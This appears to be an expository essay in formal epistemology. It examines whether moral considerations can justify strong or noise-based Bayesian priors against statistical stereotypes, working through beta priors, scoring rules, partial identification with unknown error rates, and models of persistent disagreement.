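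Babic and Johnson King deny that reason requires a probability of exactly 30% for "Mary is faculty". Anyone who insists on that figure is relying on a rule that sets the probability for the next member of a group equal to the share observed so far. Under a beta prior with parameters a and b, after observing x faculty among n women, the prediction is (a + x)/(a + b + n). This equals x/n for every possible sample only if a and b are both zero. The prior is then proportional to 1/[θ(1 − θ)], where θ (theta) is the unknown share. The area under this curve is infinite, so it is not a probability distribution, and no coherent person can start from it.

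The point is correct but does little to help Mary. A reader who initially considers every share equally likely (a = b = 1) predicts 151/502, or 30.1%. Babic and Johnson King can answer Gendler only with a coherent reader whose prediction is far from 30%, and such a reader needs a strong prior. They justify that prior with a theory of epistemic risk, the risk of being inaccurate.

### Epistemic risk

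A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a probability, depending on what turns out to be true. Someone who gives probability p to the claim that Mary is faculty receives a penalty of s₁(p) if she is and s₀(p) if she is not. The best-known rule, the Brier score, comes from weather forecasting and sets s₁(p) = (1 − p)² and s₀(p) = p².

Philosophers who use these rules usually require that the penalty grow as p moves away from the truth, that it never jump, and that the rule be strictly proper, meaning that a person whose probability is c expects the lowest penalty only from p = c. Her expected penalty is c × s₁(p) + (1 − c) × s₀(p). For the Brier score, its slope is 2(p − c), which is zero only at p = c. Under a rule that isn't strictly proper, she could expect to do better by switching to a probability she does not believe.

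Infinitely many rules pass these tests, and some of them penalize overestimates and underestimates by different amounts. One example is s₁(p) = 1/5 − (6/5)p⁵ + p⁶ with s₀(p) = p⁶.

| Probability that Mary is faculty | Brier score: she is | Brier score: she is not | Asymmetric rule: she is | Asymmetric rule: she is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.198 | 0.001 |
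| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.178 | 0.016 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.116 | 0.118 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.023 | 0.531 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

As p rises, s₁ falls and s₀ rises, both continuously, so they must cross. Babic, in *A Theory of Epistemic Risk*, calls the crossing point the risk-free credence ("credence" is the philosophers' word for a person's probability). Someone who holds it knows her penalty before she learns the truth, because the penalty is the same either way. The risk of any other credence is the area between the two penalty curves from the crossing point to that credence. Under the Brier score, the curves cross at p = 0.5. Under the asymmetric rule, they cross where p⁵ = 1/6, so p is almost exactly 0.7.

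Babic and Johnson King then suppose that the reader thinks it worse to underestimate Mary than to overestimate her, and that the reader's risk-free credence is 0.7. Before seeing any evidence, the reader may minimise her risk by choosing a prior with a mean of 0.7. On this view, the flat prior is no more neutral than hers, because it belongs to someone who thinks the two errors equally bad. They write that the trouble with that person is not irrationality "but simply that they are a jerk".

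The moral judgement that underestimating Mary is worse does not by itself yield a risk-free credence above one half, such as 0.7. At a credence of 0.5, the asymmetric rule in the table makes the penalty eleven times larger if Mary is faculty than if she is not. At the extremes the order reverses, and the penalty for false certainty that she is faculty is five times the penalty for false certainty that she is not. Multiplying all the penalties for underestimating her by some factor would not fix this, because the rule would no longer be strictly proper.

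In a 2021 blog post, Wolfgang Schwarz objects to using proper rules for this purpose. Under a proper rule, every credence looks best to the person who holds it. He argues that if someone dreads a certain error, her rule should make her want to move from a risky credence to a more cautious one, which a proper rule never does.

### How strong the prior has to be

Even if the argument succeeds, it settles only the mean of the prior. Every beta prior with a = b has a mean of 0.5, however strong it is, although Babic and Johnson King say that only the flat prior does. A reader whose prior is equivalent to having seen seven faculty and three assistants starts with a mean of 0.7, and after the study she predicts 157/510, or 31%.

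The strength she needs follows from the formula for the prediction. It exceeds one half when

(a + x)/(a + b + n) > 1/2

Doubling both sides and clearing the denominator gives 2a + 2x > a + b + n, and so

a − b > n − 2x

With 150 faculty among 500 women, the right-hand side is 200, so the imaginary faculty in her prior must outnumber the imaginary assistants by more than 200. If the prior's mean is 0.7, then a − b is 0.4 times the total number of imaginary observations, so that total must exceed 500, which gives her prior more weight than the study.

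Babic and Johnson King give a reader of the study a prior equivalent to having seen 300 faculty and 100 assistants, with a mean of 0.75. The study's data bring the counts to 450 each, so the reader thinks Mary is equally likely to be faculty or an assistant. Babic and Johnson King consider this reader just as rational as one who ends with a 31% probability that Mary is faculty, because her probabilities are coherent and she updates by Bayes' rule.

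But her belief about the group is odd. Before the study, she was nearly certain that between 71% and 79% of the women were faculty. The study alone suggests a share between 26% and 34%. After seeing it, she is nearly certain that the share is between 47% and 53%, a range that was very unlikely under both her prior and the data alone.

This result also depends on the thin tails of her prior. Suppose she puts 99% of her probability on the 300-to-100 prior and spreads the other 1% evenly over all shares from 0 to 100%. Her mean barely changes, so the argument from epistemic risk supports this prior about as well as the other. But the even spread makes a result of 150 in 500 about 10³⁹ times more probable than the strong prior does. After the study, nearly all her probability is on the even spread, and she thinks Mary is 30% likely to be faculty. She would still be reluctant after seeing the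 data only if she had been almost certain beforehand that the share was nowhere near 30%, and she had no evidence for that.

In a later paper, *Moral Encroachment under Moral Uncertainty*, Babic and Johnson King (2023) say that the strength of the prior should reflect the stakes, the relative costs of mistakes and the expected quality of the evidence. They also allow for people who are unsure which error is worse. In their example, a student tells a professor that another student assaulted her, and the professor knows that universities in the state disciplined the accused in 70 of 100 such cases. Wrongly believing the accusation and wrongly doubting it both have moral costs. If the professor thinks false accusation is worse and sets a at 10 and b at 20, the probability of guilt is about 61%. If he is moderately unsure of those two numbers, it is 64%, and if he is very unsure, it is 68%, close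 to the observed 70%. Moral doubt weakens the prior, so someone with no settled moral view predicts much as the "jerk" does.

### A hundred thousand women

Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2021) point out in *Normativity, Epistemic Rationality, and Noisy Statistical Evidence* that if the share of faculty stays at 30%, the gap required by the condition a − b > n − 2x grows in proportion to n. The table shows what a reader with a prior mean of 0.7 would need.

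| Women in the study | Faculty among them | Required gap a − b | Required pseudo-observations | Standard deviation of the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 150 | 200 | 500 | 2.0 points |
| 5,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 0.65 points |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 0.46 points |
| 100,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 100,000 | 0.14 points |

In the last row she would have to be practically certain, before seeing any data, that the share lay between 69.7% and 70.3%.

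Babic and colleagues use a coin to show how such a prior affects learning. Someone starts with a beta prior of 1,000 heads and 1,000 tails. After 19 heads in 20 tosses, her estimate of the chance of heads is 0.504. If she instead sees 100 heads in 100 tosses, her estimate is still only 0.52, although a fair coin would produce that run about once in 10³⁰ attempts. She would need 500 heads in a row to reach 0.6 and 8,000 to reach 0.9. Babic and colleagues call priors like this "extremely dogmatic", but in the terms used here they are stubborn.

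Boris Babic, one of the critics, co-wrote the original paper with Johnson King, and they anticipated part of the objection in it. They wrote that for every acceptable attitude to risk, some amount of evidence would lead the reader to think that the next woman is probably an assistant, though their morally careful reader needs more evidence than others do. They also doubted that morality requires more than this. They wrote that it would be "sanctimonious and disingenuous" to refuse ever to expect a disvalued trait in a member of a disadvantaged group, and that reluctance to take anyone for an administrative assistant suggests that there is something wrong with being one.

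This reply answers the charge that the reader ignores evidence. But it implies that Gendler's conflict returns when the sample is large enough, unless the prediction stops being morally objectionable at the same point. Babic and colleagues accept that the conflict may be unavoidable with perfect data. They turn instead to data with an unknown rate of recording errors, where they do not need a strong prior.

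### Choosing the prior to suit the sample

The reader can't avoid the problem by choosing her prior once she knows how large the study is, because the condition depends on the result, x, as well as the sample size, n. If she uses the condition to choose a and b, she has decided what to conclude and worked backwards to a prior that gives that conclusion. Her numbers satisfy Bayes' rule, but she has learned nothing about Mary from the study, since a different result would have led her to choose a different prior.

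The difficulty appears when the same data arrive in parts. Suppose the 500 women are split into five reports of 100, each with 30 faculty. A prior of 70 faculty and 30 assistants is just strong enough to put the reader at one half after the first report, with 100 of each. After the second she is at 130 faculty and 170 assistants, or 43% faculty, and after all five she is at 220 and 380, or 37%. To stay at one half, she would have to strengthen her prior before each new report. A reader who received the whole study at once, and chose a prior strong enough to offset it, would be at one half with the same information. Bayesian updating does not allow this difference, because the order and grouping of the data should not matter.

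If the reader suspects that the study misrecorded some of the women, she should account for that in the likelihood. The number of women somebody else decided to survey is not evidence about the share of faculty, so it gives her no reason to change her prior.

### Moral costs in the belief or in the action

The reader could instead keep her probability at 30% and decide how to treat Mary by weighing how bad each mistake would be morally. Suppose that talking to a professor as if she were an assistant is five times as bad as the reverse mistake. If p is the probability that Mary is faculty, the reader should treat her as faculty whenever 5p > 1 − p, which means whenever p is above one sixth. The reader's 30% is well above one sixth, and it still would be if the study had covered 100,000 women. She could also ask Mary what her job will be.

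Babic and Johnson King support their view with the example of a weather forecaster who worries more about missing a tornado than about raising a false alarm. The example supports letting that worry affect the forecaster's actions at least as well as it supports letting it affect the forecaster's probabilities. A forecaster can report a 10% chance of a tornado and still recommend sounding the siren, and people can use the 10% figure to make other decisions. If the forecaster inflates the figure to 60% because missing a tornado would be terrible, people who weigh the two errors differently get bad information.

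After the study, a reader with the strong prior expects about half of the women employed at universities to be faculty, so she will also underestimate how unequal the universities are. How likely she thinks a woman is to be faculty depends on whether that woman took part. Babic and Johnson King accept that if Mary were one of the 500, and the reader knew nothing to distinguish her from the others, the probability that Mary is faculty would have to be 30%. For a woman outside the study, it is 50%.

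This solution does not satisfy philosophers who think a belief can wrong someone even if nobody acts on it. In *Radical Moral Encroachment*, Basu compares it to the promise of a man who believes that women are bad drivers but says he will never treat them differently. She says the belief is still insulting. Goodsell and Hawthorne (2024), in *Morality Does Not Encroach*, try to separate the belief from the behaviour with an invented case. A union organiser visits a club where, because of discrimination, almost everyone of her ethnicity is on the staff. She assumes that a man of that ethnicity works there and introduces herself, hoping to recruit him, but he is a member and an eminent scholar. She had the same kind of evidence as the woman at the Cosmos Club and made the same mistake, yet it is far from clear that she wronged him. This suggests that much of the wrong to Franklin lay in the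 order to fetch a coat.

### Moral encroachment

Babic and Johnson King try to show that the morally attractive belief is permissible, whereas most other replies to Gendler try to show that the objectionable belief is unjustified. Many of those replies rely on moral encroachment, the view that moral considerations help determine whether a belief is epistemically justified (justified as a matter of evidence and knowledge).

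In Basu's version, a belief is justified only if the evidence makes it probable enough, and this threshold rises when the belief risks wronging someone. She imagines a club with 500 guests, five of them black, and 50 staff, all of them black. The probability that a black man there is on the staff is 50/55, or 91%. A 90% chance of rain is enough to justify believing that it will rain, but in her view a 91% chance is not enough to justify believing that the man is on the staff.

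Bolinger (2018), in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, distinguishes having a high credence in a claim from accepting it. Accepting a claim means ignoring the possibility that it is false when deciding what to do. Roughly, this is rational only if being certain of the claim would not change which action is best, or if the evidence directly entitles the person to dismiss the alternative. The woman at the Cosmos Club could be 91% sure that Franklin was an attendant, but she was not entitled to take it for granted.

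Babic and Johnson King summarise three other proposals that locate the fault elsewhere. Sarah Moss argues that because the setting is morally charged, people must rule out the possibility that the individual is an exception, which group statistics cannot do. Georgi Gardiner says that statistical evidence supports only a hedged belief ("she is probably an assistant"), and that people go wrong by dropping the hedge. Jessie Munton objects that people may misrepresent how generally a statistic applies.

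Gardiner's and Bolinger's accounts explain well why nobody should assume that Mary is an assistant, but they leave the 30% unchanged. Goodsell and Hawthorne argue that this is a problem for the whole approach, because many of the attitudes that offend people fall short of belief. A woman who grips her handbag when a stranger of a certain ethnicity approaches thinks it only a little more likely that he will rob her, without believing that he will. If morality makes her attitude unjustified, it must affect probabilities too.

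Their case against moral influence on probabilities starts with arithmetic. A visitor named Victor knows that 10 of the 1,000 women at a company are managers. If his probabilities are coherent, the average probability he gives to each woman's being a manager must be 1%. He can give Joan, whom he hears in the corridor, a higher probability only by giving some other woman a lower one. Babic and Johnson King answer that such cases are rare, since people nearly always know something more about the individual. But the average must be 1% even if Victor knows more about some of the women than others, so raising Joan's probability on moral grounds still requires lowering someone else's.

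Mary's case is different, because the reader does not know the overall share. Goodsell and Hawthorne therefore change the example. Victor now picks 300 of the 1,000 women from a list, apparently at random, and learns that none of them is a manager. This would happen about 3% of the time if 10 of the 1,000 were managers, and about once in 10¹⁷ times if 100 were. To keep expecting many managers, he must suspect that something steered his selection towards women who are not managers. Without evidence, they say, that is a conspiracy theory. The suspicion is also too lenient towards a sexist company, since a sample of 300 with no managers is good evidence against whoever makes the promotions.

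Victor could avoid the conspiracy theory if his prior were strong enough. With 300 pseudo-observations of managers and 100 of non-managers, he would still expect 43% of the remaining women to be managers, and he could believe the selection was perfectly random. Goodsell and Hawthorne reply that such confidence is "manifestly irrational" in someone with no particular information about the company, and morally dubious because it overlooks the barriers women face.

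Babic and Johnson King cannot reply that any coherent prior is acceptable, because they say that some attitudes to risk are not permissible, though they leave open where the limits lie. Richard Pettigrew's book *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* gives them some support. According to a 2025 review by Babic in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Pettigrew's theory implies that reason permits more than one prior, and therefore usually more than one posterior after the same evidence. But that does not show that reason permits a prior worth 400 imaginary women. The reader met none of these women, and her moral reasons for being careful with Mary are not evidence about how many women are faculty.

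## The Recruitment study: 100,000 records and an unknown error rate

A reader with a mild prior can also reach an estimate far from the share a study found, however large the study, if she doubts the accuracy of its records. Babic and colleagues prefer to rely on such doubts rather than on the very strong prior that the Gender Bias Study required. In their example, Recruitment, researchers collect evaluations of 100,000 men and 100,000 women in junior posts at investment banks. The evaluators rate 70% of the men but 30% of the women as fit to become directors, or "talented" for short. The reader then meets Alice, who has applied for a job at the reader's bank, and wonders how likely Alice is to be talented.

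The reader suspects that evaluators overlook some talented women, and not only through clerical slips. Babic and colleagues compare the ratings to the LSAT, the American law school admission test, on which someone who would make an excellent law student can score badly because of illness, anxiety or poor preparation.

### One product, two unknowns

Let θ be the share of women who really are talented, and λ (lambda) the share of talented women whom evaluators rate as untalented. Suppose for now that evaluators never make the opposite mistake. A woman then receives the rating "talented" only if she is talented and the evaluators notice, so the share of women with that rating is

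φ = θ(1 − λ)

If x of n women receive it, the likelihood is

[θ(1 − λ)]ˣ × [1 − θ(1 − λ)]ⁿ⁻ˣ

The two unknowns appear only as a product. From 100,000 records the reader can learn this product to within about 0.3 percentage points, but she can't separate its factors. The data are equally probable if 30% of women are talented and the evaluators make no errors, if 50% are talented and the evaluators miss 40% of them, or if all women are talented and the evaluators miss 70%. Even a study of a billion women could not distinguish these cases.

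So θ is not identified, although the reader meets the other conditions for learning the truth. Gustafson (2020), in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, describes such problems in general, dividing the unknowns into a part on which the data depend and a remainder. Unlimited data reveal the first part but leave the probabilities of the remainder, given the first part, exactly as they were in the prior. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) similarly concludes that the data determine a region of possible values and the prior determines the probabilities within it. In Recruitment, the region is the curve of all pairs whose product is 0.3.

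How much this matters depends on the size of the region. Gustafson's example is an HIV survey of 787 people, of whom 699 tested negative, 52 tested positive and 36 had no result. Without an assumption about the missing results, no amount of further data of this kind would show how many of the 36 were positive. But the rate in the sample must lie between 6.6% and 11.2%, which may be precise enough for many purposes. In Recruitment, the possible talent rates run from 30% to 100%.

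### Where the reader ends up

Babic and colleagues give the reader a Beta(7, 3) prior for talent, with a mean of 70%, and a Beta(3, 7) prior for the error rate, with a mean of 30%. Each prior is equivalent to only ten pseudo-observations. In their simulation, the posterior for θ has a mean of about 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.11. If the reader had ruled out errors, the mean would have been 0.30 and the standard deviation 0.001. After using all the records, she thinks Alice is slightly more likely than not to be talented.

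In an appendix they derive the exact posterior for an unlimited sample. Once the reader knows that φ is 0.3, each talent rate θ goes with exactly one error rate, 1 − 0.3/θ. The posterior density of θ is therefore proportional to the prior density of θ, times the prior density of that error rate, times 1/θ. (The last factor is there because a small interval of φ corresponds to an interval of λ that is 1/θ times as wide.) With the two beta priors this is

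θ⁶(1 − θ)² × (1 − 0.3/θ)²(0.3/θ)⁶ × 1/θ ∝ (1 − θ)²(θ − 0.3)²/θ³

for θ above 0.3, and zero below. The mean of this curve is 0.56 and its standard deviation is 0.13, slightly more than in the simulation. About 95% of the probability lies between 0.36 and 0.84.

The mean ends up near the middle because she attributes an unexpected shortfall to two causes. She expected 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of the women to be rated as talented, but only 30% were. Either fewer women are talented than she thought or the evaluators miss more of those who are. Her priors for talent and for correct recording are the same, so she revises both equally. Her estimate of talent falls from 70% to 56%, and her estimate of the error rate rises from 30% to 44%.

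Because the evaluators can miss talent but never invent it, they cannot rate more women as talented than actually are, so θ cannot be below 0.3. This is the only firm conclusion she can draw from the records, and it barely changes her beliefs, because her prior gave values below 0.3 a probability of only 0.4%. The records also make very high talent rates less plausible, since these require error rates that she thought unlikely. Her probability that more than 70% of women are talented drops from 54% to 16%.

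Even the lower limit of 0.3 depends on the assumption that errors run in one direction. If evaluators also rate a share ξ (xi) of untalented women as talented, then

φ = θ(1 − λ) + (1 − θ)ξ

and the records would fit a world with no talented women at all, in which evaluators overrate 30% of the untalented. A survey of Covid-19 infections in Santa Clara County, California, ran into this difficulty. The measured rate was 1.5%, and the test's rate of false positives, as estimated from earlier samples, was 0.5%. Since that second figure was itself uncertain, false positives might have explained nearly all of the result. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) finds that the posterior for the true infection rate has a second peak at zero.

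### How many clean records 100,000 noisy ones are worth

Babic and colleagues measure the loss of information by the effective sample size, the number of error-free records that would have left the reader equally uncertain. For a beta distribution with mean m and parameters a and b, the variance is m(1 − m)/(a + b + 1). Solving for a + b gives the total number of pseudo-observations, and subtracting those already in the prior leaves the contribution of the data:

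effective sample size = m(1 − m)/variance − 1 − (prior pseudo-observations)

For the unlimited sample, m is 0.562 and the variance is 0.0166, so the effective sample size is 14.8 − 1 − 10, or 3.8. The simulated standard deviation of 0.11 would give about eight, but Babic and colleagues report 3.7 for 100,000 records, in line with the exact limit. Ten noisy records are equivalent to 1.4 clean ones, 100 to 3.2 and 1,000 to 3.6. The next 99,000 add a tenth of a clean record. The reader's final belief is roughly that of someone who started with the same prior and learned without error that one woman was talented and three were not. When Babic and colleagues allow errors in both directions, the effective sample size falls below two.

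The reader does not know how many of the 70,000 women rated "untalented" deserve the rating. If she knew the number, she would have 100,000 accurate observations and could apply the usual beta formula. Without it, she has to average 70,001 possible posteriors, one for each possible number, weighting each by the probability of that number. The idea goes back to Gaba and Winkler's *Implications of Errors in Survey Data* (1992), which studied surveys in which people recall their purchases and found that analysts who ignore errors in the answers get unrealistically narrow ranges.

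Babic and colleagues emphasise that the loss is severe even when the reader expects few errors. If she expects evaluators to miss about 6% of talented women, the 100,000 records have an effective sample size of only 117. But a small effective sample size does not by itself make her optimistic about Alice's chances. For each expected error rate, the table shows their effective sample size and the prediction their limiting formula gives under an error prior with that mean: Beta(1, 15), Beta(1, 9) or Beta(3, 7).

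| Expected share of talented women whom evaluators miss | Effective sample size | Probability that Alice is talented |
|---|---|---|
| None, with certainty | 100,000 | 0.30 |
| 6% | 117 | 0.34 |
| 10% | 16 | 0.39 |
| 30% | 4 | 0.56 |

A reader who expects an error rate of 6% again thinks that Alice is probably untalented. To give Alice an even chance of being talented, the reader must expect evaluators to miss about a fifth of talented women. The claim that a reader who allows for noise will "ordinarily" avoid the conflict therefore depends on the error rate, which we can't determine from the records.

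The prior for the error rate λ still matters however many records accumulate. By Babic and colleagues' own theorem, a flat prior for λ gives θ a limiting mean of 0.67 instead of 0.56. This contradicts their statement that starting with a flat prior, as they suggest a reader might, would have "only a negligible effect on inference" after thousands of observations. The prior for talent also has a permanent effect: if the reader keeps the Beta(3, 7) prior for errors but starts with a flat prior for talent, the limiting mean is 0.47.

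The model also assumes that the two priors are independent, so learning the talent rate would tell her nothing about the error rate. Babic and colleagues contrast this with a survey of marijuana use, where people in a conservative city both use less and lie more. They concede that independence is unlikely to be exact for women in banking, since women whom evaluators keep underrating may lose confidence and perform worse. *Inferences with an Unknown Noise Level in a Bernoulli Process* (Gaba 1993) develops a model in which the noise depends on the unknown proportion. Such a model might be more realistic, but the reader would still have to specify how noise depends on talent.

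### Readers who never agree

Suppose two readers of the study both start with the Beta(7, 3) prior for talent, so they expect about 70% of women to be talented. One expects evaluators to miss 30% of talented women, and the other expects them to miss 6%. After 100,000 records, the first reader estimates that 56% of women are talented, and the second estimates 34%. Both predict that evaluators will rate 30% of women as talented in the next evaluations, but they will never agree on how much of that rate is due to talent and how much to evaluators missing talented women.

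Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006) prove in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* that this happens very generally. Two people watch the same endless series of signals, each either a or b, and want to know whether state A or state B produces them. In the usual model, both know how often each signal occurs in each state, and they eventually agree. Acemoglu and colleagues instead assume that each person is unsure of these frequencies and gives every possible frequency some probability density in both states.

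As the series grows, both people learn the long-run frequency of a, which they can call ρ (rho). After that, further signals tell them nothing new, and their belief about the state follows from

odds of A after the signals = odds of A before × (density of ρ in state A)/(density of ρ in state B)

An infinite series of signals counts here as one observation of ρ, with a finite likelihood ratio, so neither person ever becomes certain of the state. With known frequencies the ratio would grow without limit. Suppose that the two people read signals in the same way, but one starts with a probability of 1/3 for A and the other with 2/3. The second person's odds are four times the first's at the start and always remain four times as high. Both can work out in advance that they will still disagree.

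If the two also read signals differently, shared evidence can push them further apart, as it did with the two readers of the study. Acemoglu and colleagues show that for any pair of people whose likelihood ratios always differ by at least some fixed amount, there are starting beliefs from which the disagreement is certain to grow. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem still holds, because the two people's forecasts of future signals do converge.

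*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that disagreement need not shrink to nothing even when people are almost sure how to read the signals. Suppose one person is nearly certain that signal a will make up about 70% of the signals in state A and 30% in state B, while another is nearly certain of 75% and 25%. Each leaves a tiny probability that the signals are uninformative. If the frequency turns out to be 70%, the first becomes almost sure of A, but the second finds that figure so unexpected that she concludes the signals mean nothing and returns to her prior. If their priors for A were 1/3 and 2/3, their final beliefs differ by at least 1/3 whatever the frequency, even though each was confident of learning the truth. Their beliefs can also stay close for a long time before separating, so agreement after a moderate sample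 doesn't guarantee agreement later.

The result depends on how people treat frequencies they thought very unlikely. If their uncertainty has thin tails, like those of a normal distribution, the lasting disagreement disappears as the uncertainty shrinks, but with thick tails it can remain. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that too much favourable evidence may arouse suspicion. In their example, a university president hears that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work, and a candidate for promotion has three papers in it. Two more would impress her, but 2,000 would make her doubt what she had heard about the journal.

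### A defence that works in any direction

The noise model could also protect a belief that most people would like much less. A man might expect only 30% of women to be talented and think that evaluators, anxious to seem fair, rate some untalented women as talented. Suppose he has Beta(3, 7) priors for both rates, and evaluators rated 70% of 100,000 women as talented. His problem is the mirror image of the reader's, so he ends with a probability of 0.44 that the next woman is talented. His priors are as mild as the reader's, and he updates correctly.

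Babic and colleagues accept that someone could assume that the workplace favours women and would then have to conclude that women like Alice are less talented than men. But they argue that the prior for errors should reflect the actual world, in which women have faced discrimination. If women held the privileges that men now hold, the stereotypes would be different too, and the reader might have to worry about errors in men's records.

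This is a good answer to the man, provided that evidence supports the reader's prior. History, studies of bias and knowledge of how banks evaluate people can give her reasons to expect errors against women. But Babic and colleagues also allow a reader's priors to reflect her attitude to epistemic risk, partly or wholly. In a study without errors, enough records will override a morally chosen prior for the share of faculty members, but no number of records will override a morally chosen prior for the error rate. Someone who objects to the strong prior because it resists evidence should therefore object more to a morally chosen prior for the error rate, unless separate evidence supports it.

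They also reply that they cannot guarantee that the conflict will be avoided, and regard this as a virtue because the model "will enable us to detect" true differences between groups where they exist. They are partly right, since the reader's belief does respond to the records. If evaluators had rated only 5% of the women as talented, her estimate would have been 26% instead of 56%. If the men's ratings are accurate, 70% of men are talented, and her best guess is still that women are 14 points behind, although the records show a gap of 40.

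But the reader can detect a difference and still measure it incorrectly. Suppose the evaluators make no errors and only 30% of women are talented. Her prior for the error rate λ has zero density at λ = 0, so in the limit her density at a share of exactly 0.3 is also zero, and she will go on believing that the share is about 56%.

She might try to guard against this by giving accurate records their own prior probability, say one half. Gustafson examines priors of this kind. His formula for unlimited data compares how much prior density each hypothesis gave to the frequency that actually occurs. Because she expected 70% of women to be talented, she finds a rate of 30% much easier to explain with errors than without, and her odds end up at about 14 to one in favour of errors. With a flat prior for talent, the odds would be only 1.5 to one. Nearly all of her new confidence that the evaluators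 are biased comes from her initial opinion of women's talent, which the evaluations were supposed to test.

### Evidence from outside the records

To get further, the reader needs evidence about the evaluations themselves. If she knows how often evaluators recognise talented women (the sensitivity, S) and how often they correctly rate untalented ones (the specificity, C), she can recover the true share from the recorded share P. *A Bayesian Approach to Latent Class Modeling*, which concerns diagnoses of schizophrenia in administrative databases, gives the formula:

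true share = (P + C − 1)/(S + C − 1)

With P = 0.3, S = 0.6 and C = 1, 50% of women are talented. If evaluators also overrate 5% of the untalented, C is 0.95 and the share is 45%.

An audit is the direct way to estimate these rates. Suppose a careful review identifies 100 women who are certainly talented and finds that evaluators had missed 40 of them. If evaluators make only this kind of error, the reader's estimate for all women is about 50%, with a standard deviation of about 0.04 instead of 0.13. Those 100 audited cases reduce her uncertainty far more than the 100,000 unaudited records did. This is routine in medicine, and *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* concludes that adjustment is easy once a validation study has established how accurate a test is. Katz and Katz (2008), in *Correcting for Survey Misreports using Auxiliary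 Information*, use outside data on patterns of misreporting to make a similar correction for people who misreport whether they voted.

Banks have no laboratory test for talent, but a second rating can partly replace one. *Posterior-based proposals for speeding up Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2019) notes, in an example about estimating the prevalence of a disease, that without a gold standard, inference requires at least two independent results per person. If the panels' only errors are failures to recognize talented women, a share θ(1 − λ) of women get a good rating from the first panel, and a share θ(1 − λ)² get one from both. The second share divided by the first is 1 − λ. If 60% of the women with a good rating from the first panel also get one from the second, the error rate λ is 40% and the talent rate θ is 0.3/0.6, or 50%.

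The calculation fails if the panels share a prejudice. Suppose that half of the women are talented and both panels overlook the same 40% of these talented women, perhaps those who do not promote themselves. The panels then agree on every woman, the apparent error rate is zero, and the reader concludes that 30% are talented. The reader already suspects that bias against women is widespread, so she has little reason to assume that the panels err independently.

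Evidence from later outcomes is harder to dismiss. Benson, Li and Shue (2022), in *"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap*, studied 29,809 management-track workers at a large North American retail chain, where supervisors rated both current performance and future potential. Women were 7.4% more likely than men to get the top performance rating but 28% less likely to get the top potential rating. Yet women later earned higher performance ratings than men who had received the same performance and potential ratings. Performance ratings might be biased too, but women also outperformed men among sales workers, for whom the researchers had detailed sales figures. In a 2025 summary, Benson and colleagues name stereotyping and the wish to retain staff who might leave as two causes of the gap in potential ratings.

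What people did after the rating is evidence for errors in the direction the reader suspects, but it doesn't give her a value for λ in investment banking. Benson and colleagues found that ratings of potential, though biased, still helped to predict performance, and that ignoring them when promoting people would have lowered the average performance of those promoted.

Even good data on outcomes may not answer Babic and colleagues' question, because they define θ as the share of women who would succeed under ideal conditions, identical to those of men, while women's later careers take place under actual conditions. A woman who lacks a mentor may do worse as a director than she would have with one, and her record would then confirm a low rating that understates how well she would do under ideal conditions. An employer who wants to forecast Alice's results at the bank as it is needs a different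 quantity, which the bank can eventually observe. An outcome under present conditions is another noisy record of success under ideal ones, and the reader must again estimate its error rate from another source.

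## An observer who is certain of his own ability

The reader of the Recruitment study could not separate talent from the evaluators' errors because her records depended only on the product of the two. Other people have data that would let them separate the causes of success, but are still wrong about every group because they are certain of something false about themselves. In a paper published in the Review of Economic Studies in March 2026, Heidhues and colleagues model a man who overrates his own ability and then tries to explain how everyone else is doing.

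### Ability, discrimination and luck

The observer watches many people, himself included, over a long time. Each time he sees how well a person j from group g is doing, for example in pay or status, and he knows that

result of j = ability of j + φ_g × θ + noise

Here θ (theta) is the strength of discrimination, and φ_g (phi) is how much one unit of it raises or lowers results in group g. Discrimination only redistributes, so some groups lose what others gain. The observer allows for the possibility that θ is zero. Alongside the results, he sees direct signals of discrimination, such as incidents at work or research reports, each equal to θ plus its own noise.

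The observer knows who belongs to which group and which groups would gain or lose from discrimination. His prior has full support over the strength of discrimination and everyone else's ability, and he updates it by Bayes' rule. His only error is a dogmatic prior about himself, since he is certain that his ability is higher than it really is.

If the observer were not certain of his own ability, he would learn every unknown. The direct signals would reveal θ, and he could then find each person's ability, including his own, by subtracting the effect of θ from that person's average result.

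Let Δ be the amount by which he overrates himself, w the noise variance of his own results, and v the noise variance of the direct signals. In the long run, if he belongs to group g, his errors are

error about θ = −Δ × φ_g v / (w + φ_g² v)

error about the ability of someone in group h = Δ × φ_g φ_h v / (w + φ_g² v)

He therefore overestimates discrimination that hurts his group and underestimates discrimination that helps it. He overrates people whom discrimination affects in the same direction as him, and underrates those whom it affects in the opposite direction. With several kinds of discrimination, the products φ_g φ_h v and φ_g² v become sums over all of them.

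### Two equal groups

The simplest case has two groups of the same size, with φ = 1 for the observer's group and φ = −1 for the other, so θ is the favour shown to his own group. There is actually no discrimination and everyone's ability is 0, but he is sure that his own ability is 1.

If he believed that θ was 0, his results would fall short of his expectations by a full point on average, for ever. If he believed that discrimination cost his group a point, his results would make sense, but the direct signals should then average −1, and they average 0. No value of θ fits both. By Berk's theorem his belief settles on the permitted value that fits least badly. With normal noise, this is the value that minimises the squared misfits, each divided by its noise variance:

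(1 + θ)²/w + θ²/v

Setting the slope to zero gives (1 + θ)/w + θ/v = 0, and so

θ = −v/(v + w)

Other people's results do not appear in the sum because he has no fixed opinion of their abilities. Whatever he believes about θ, he can find abilities that fit their results exactly.

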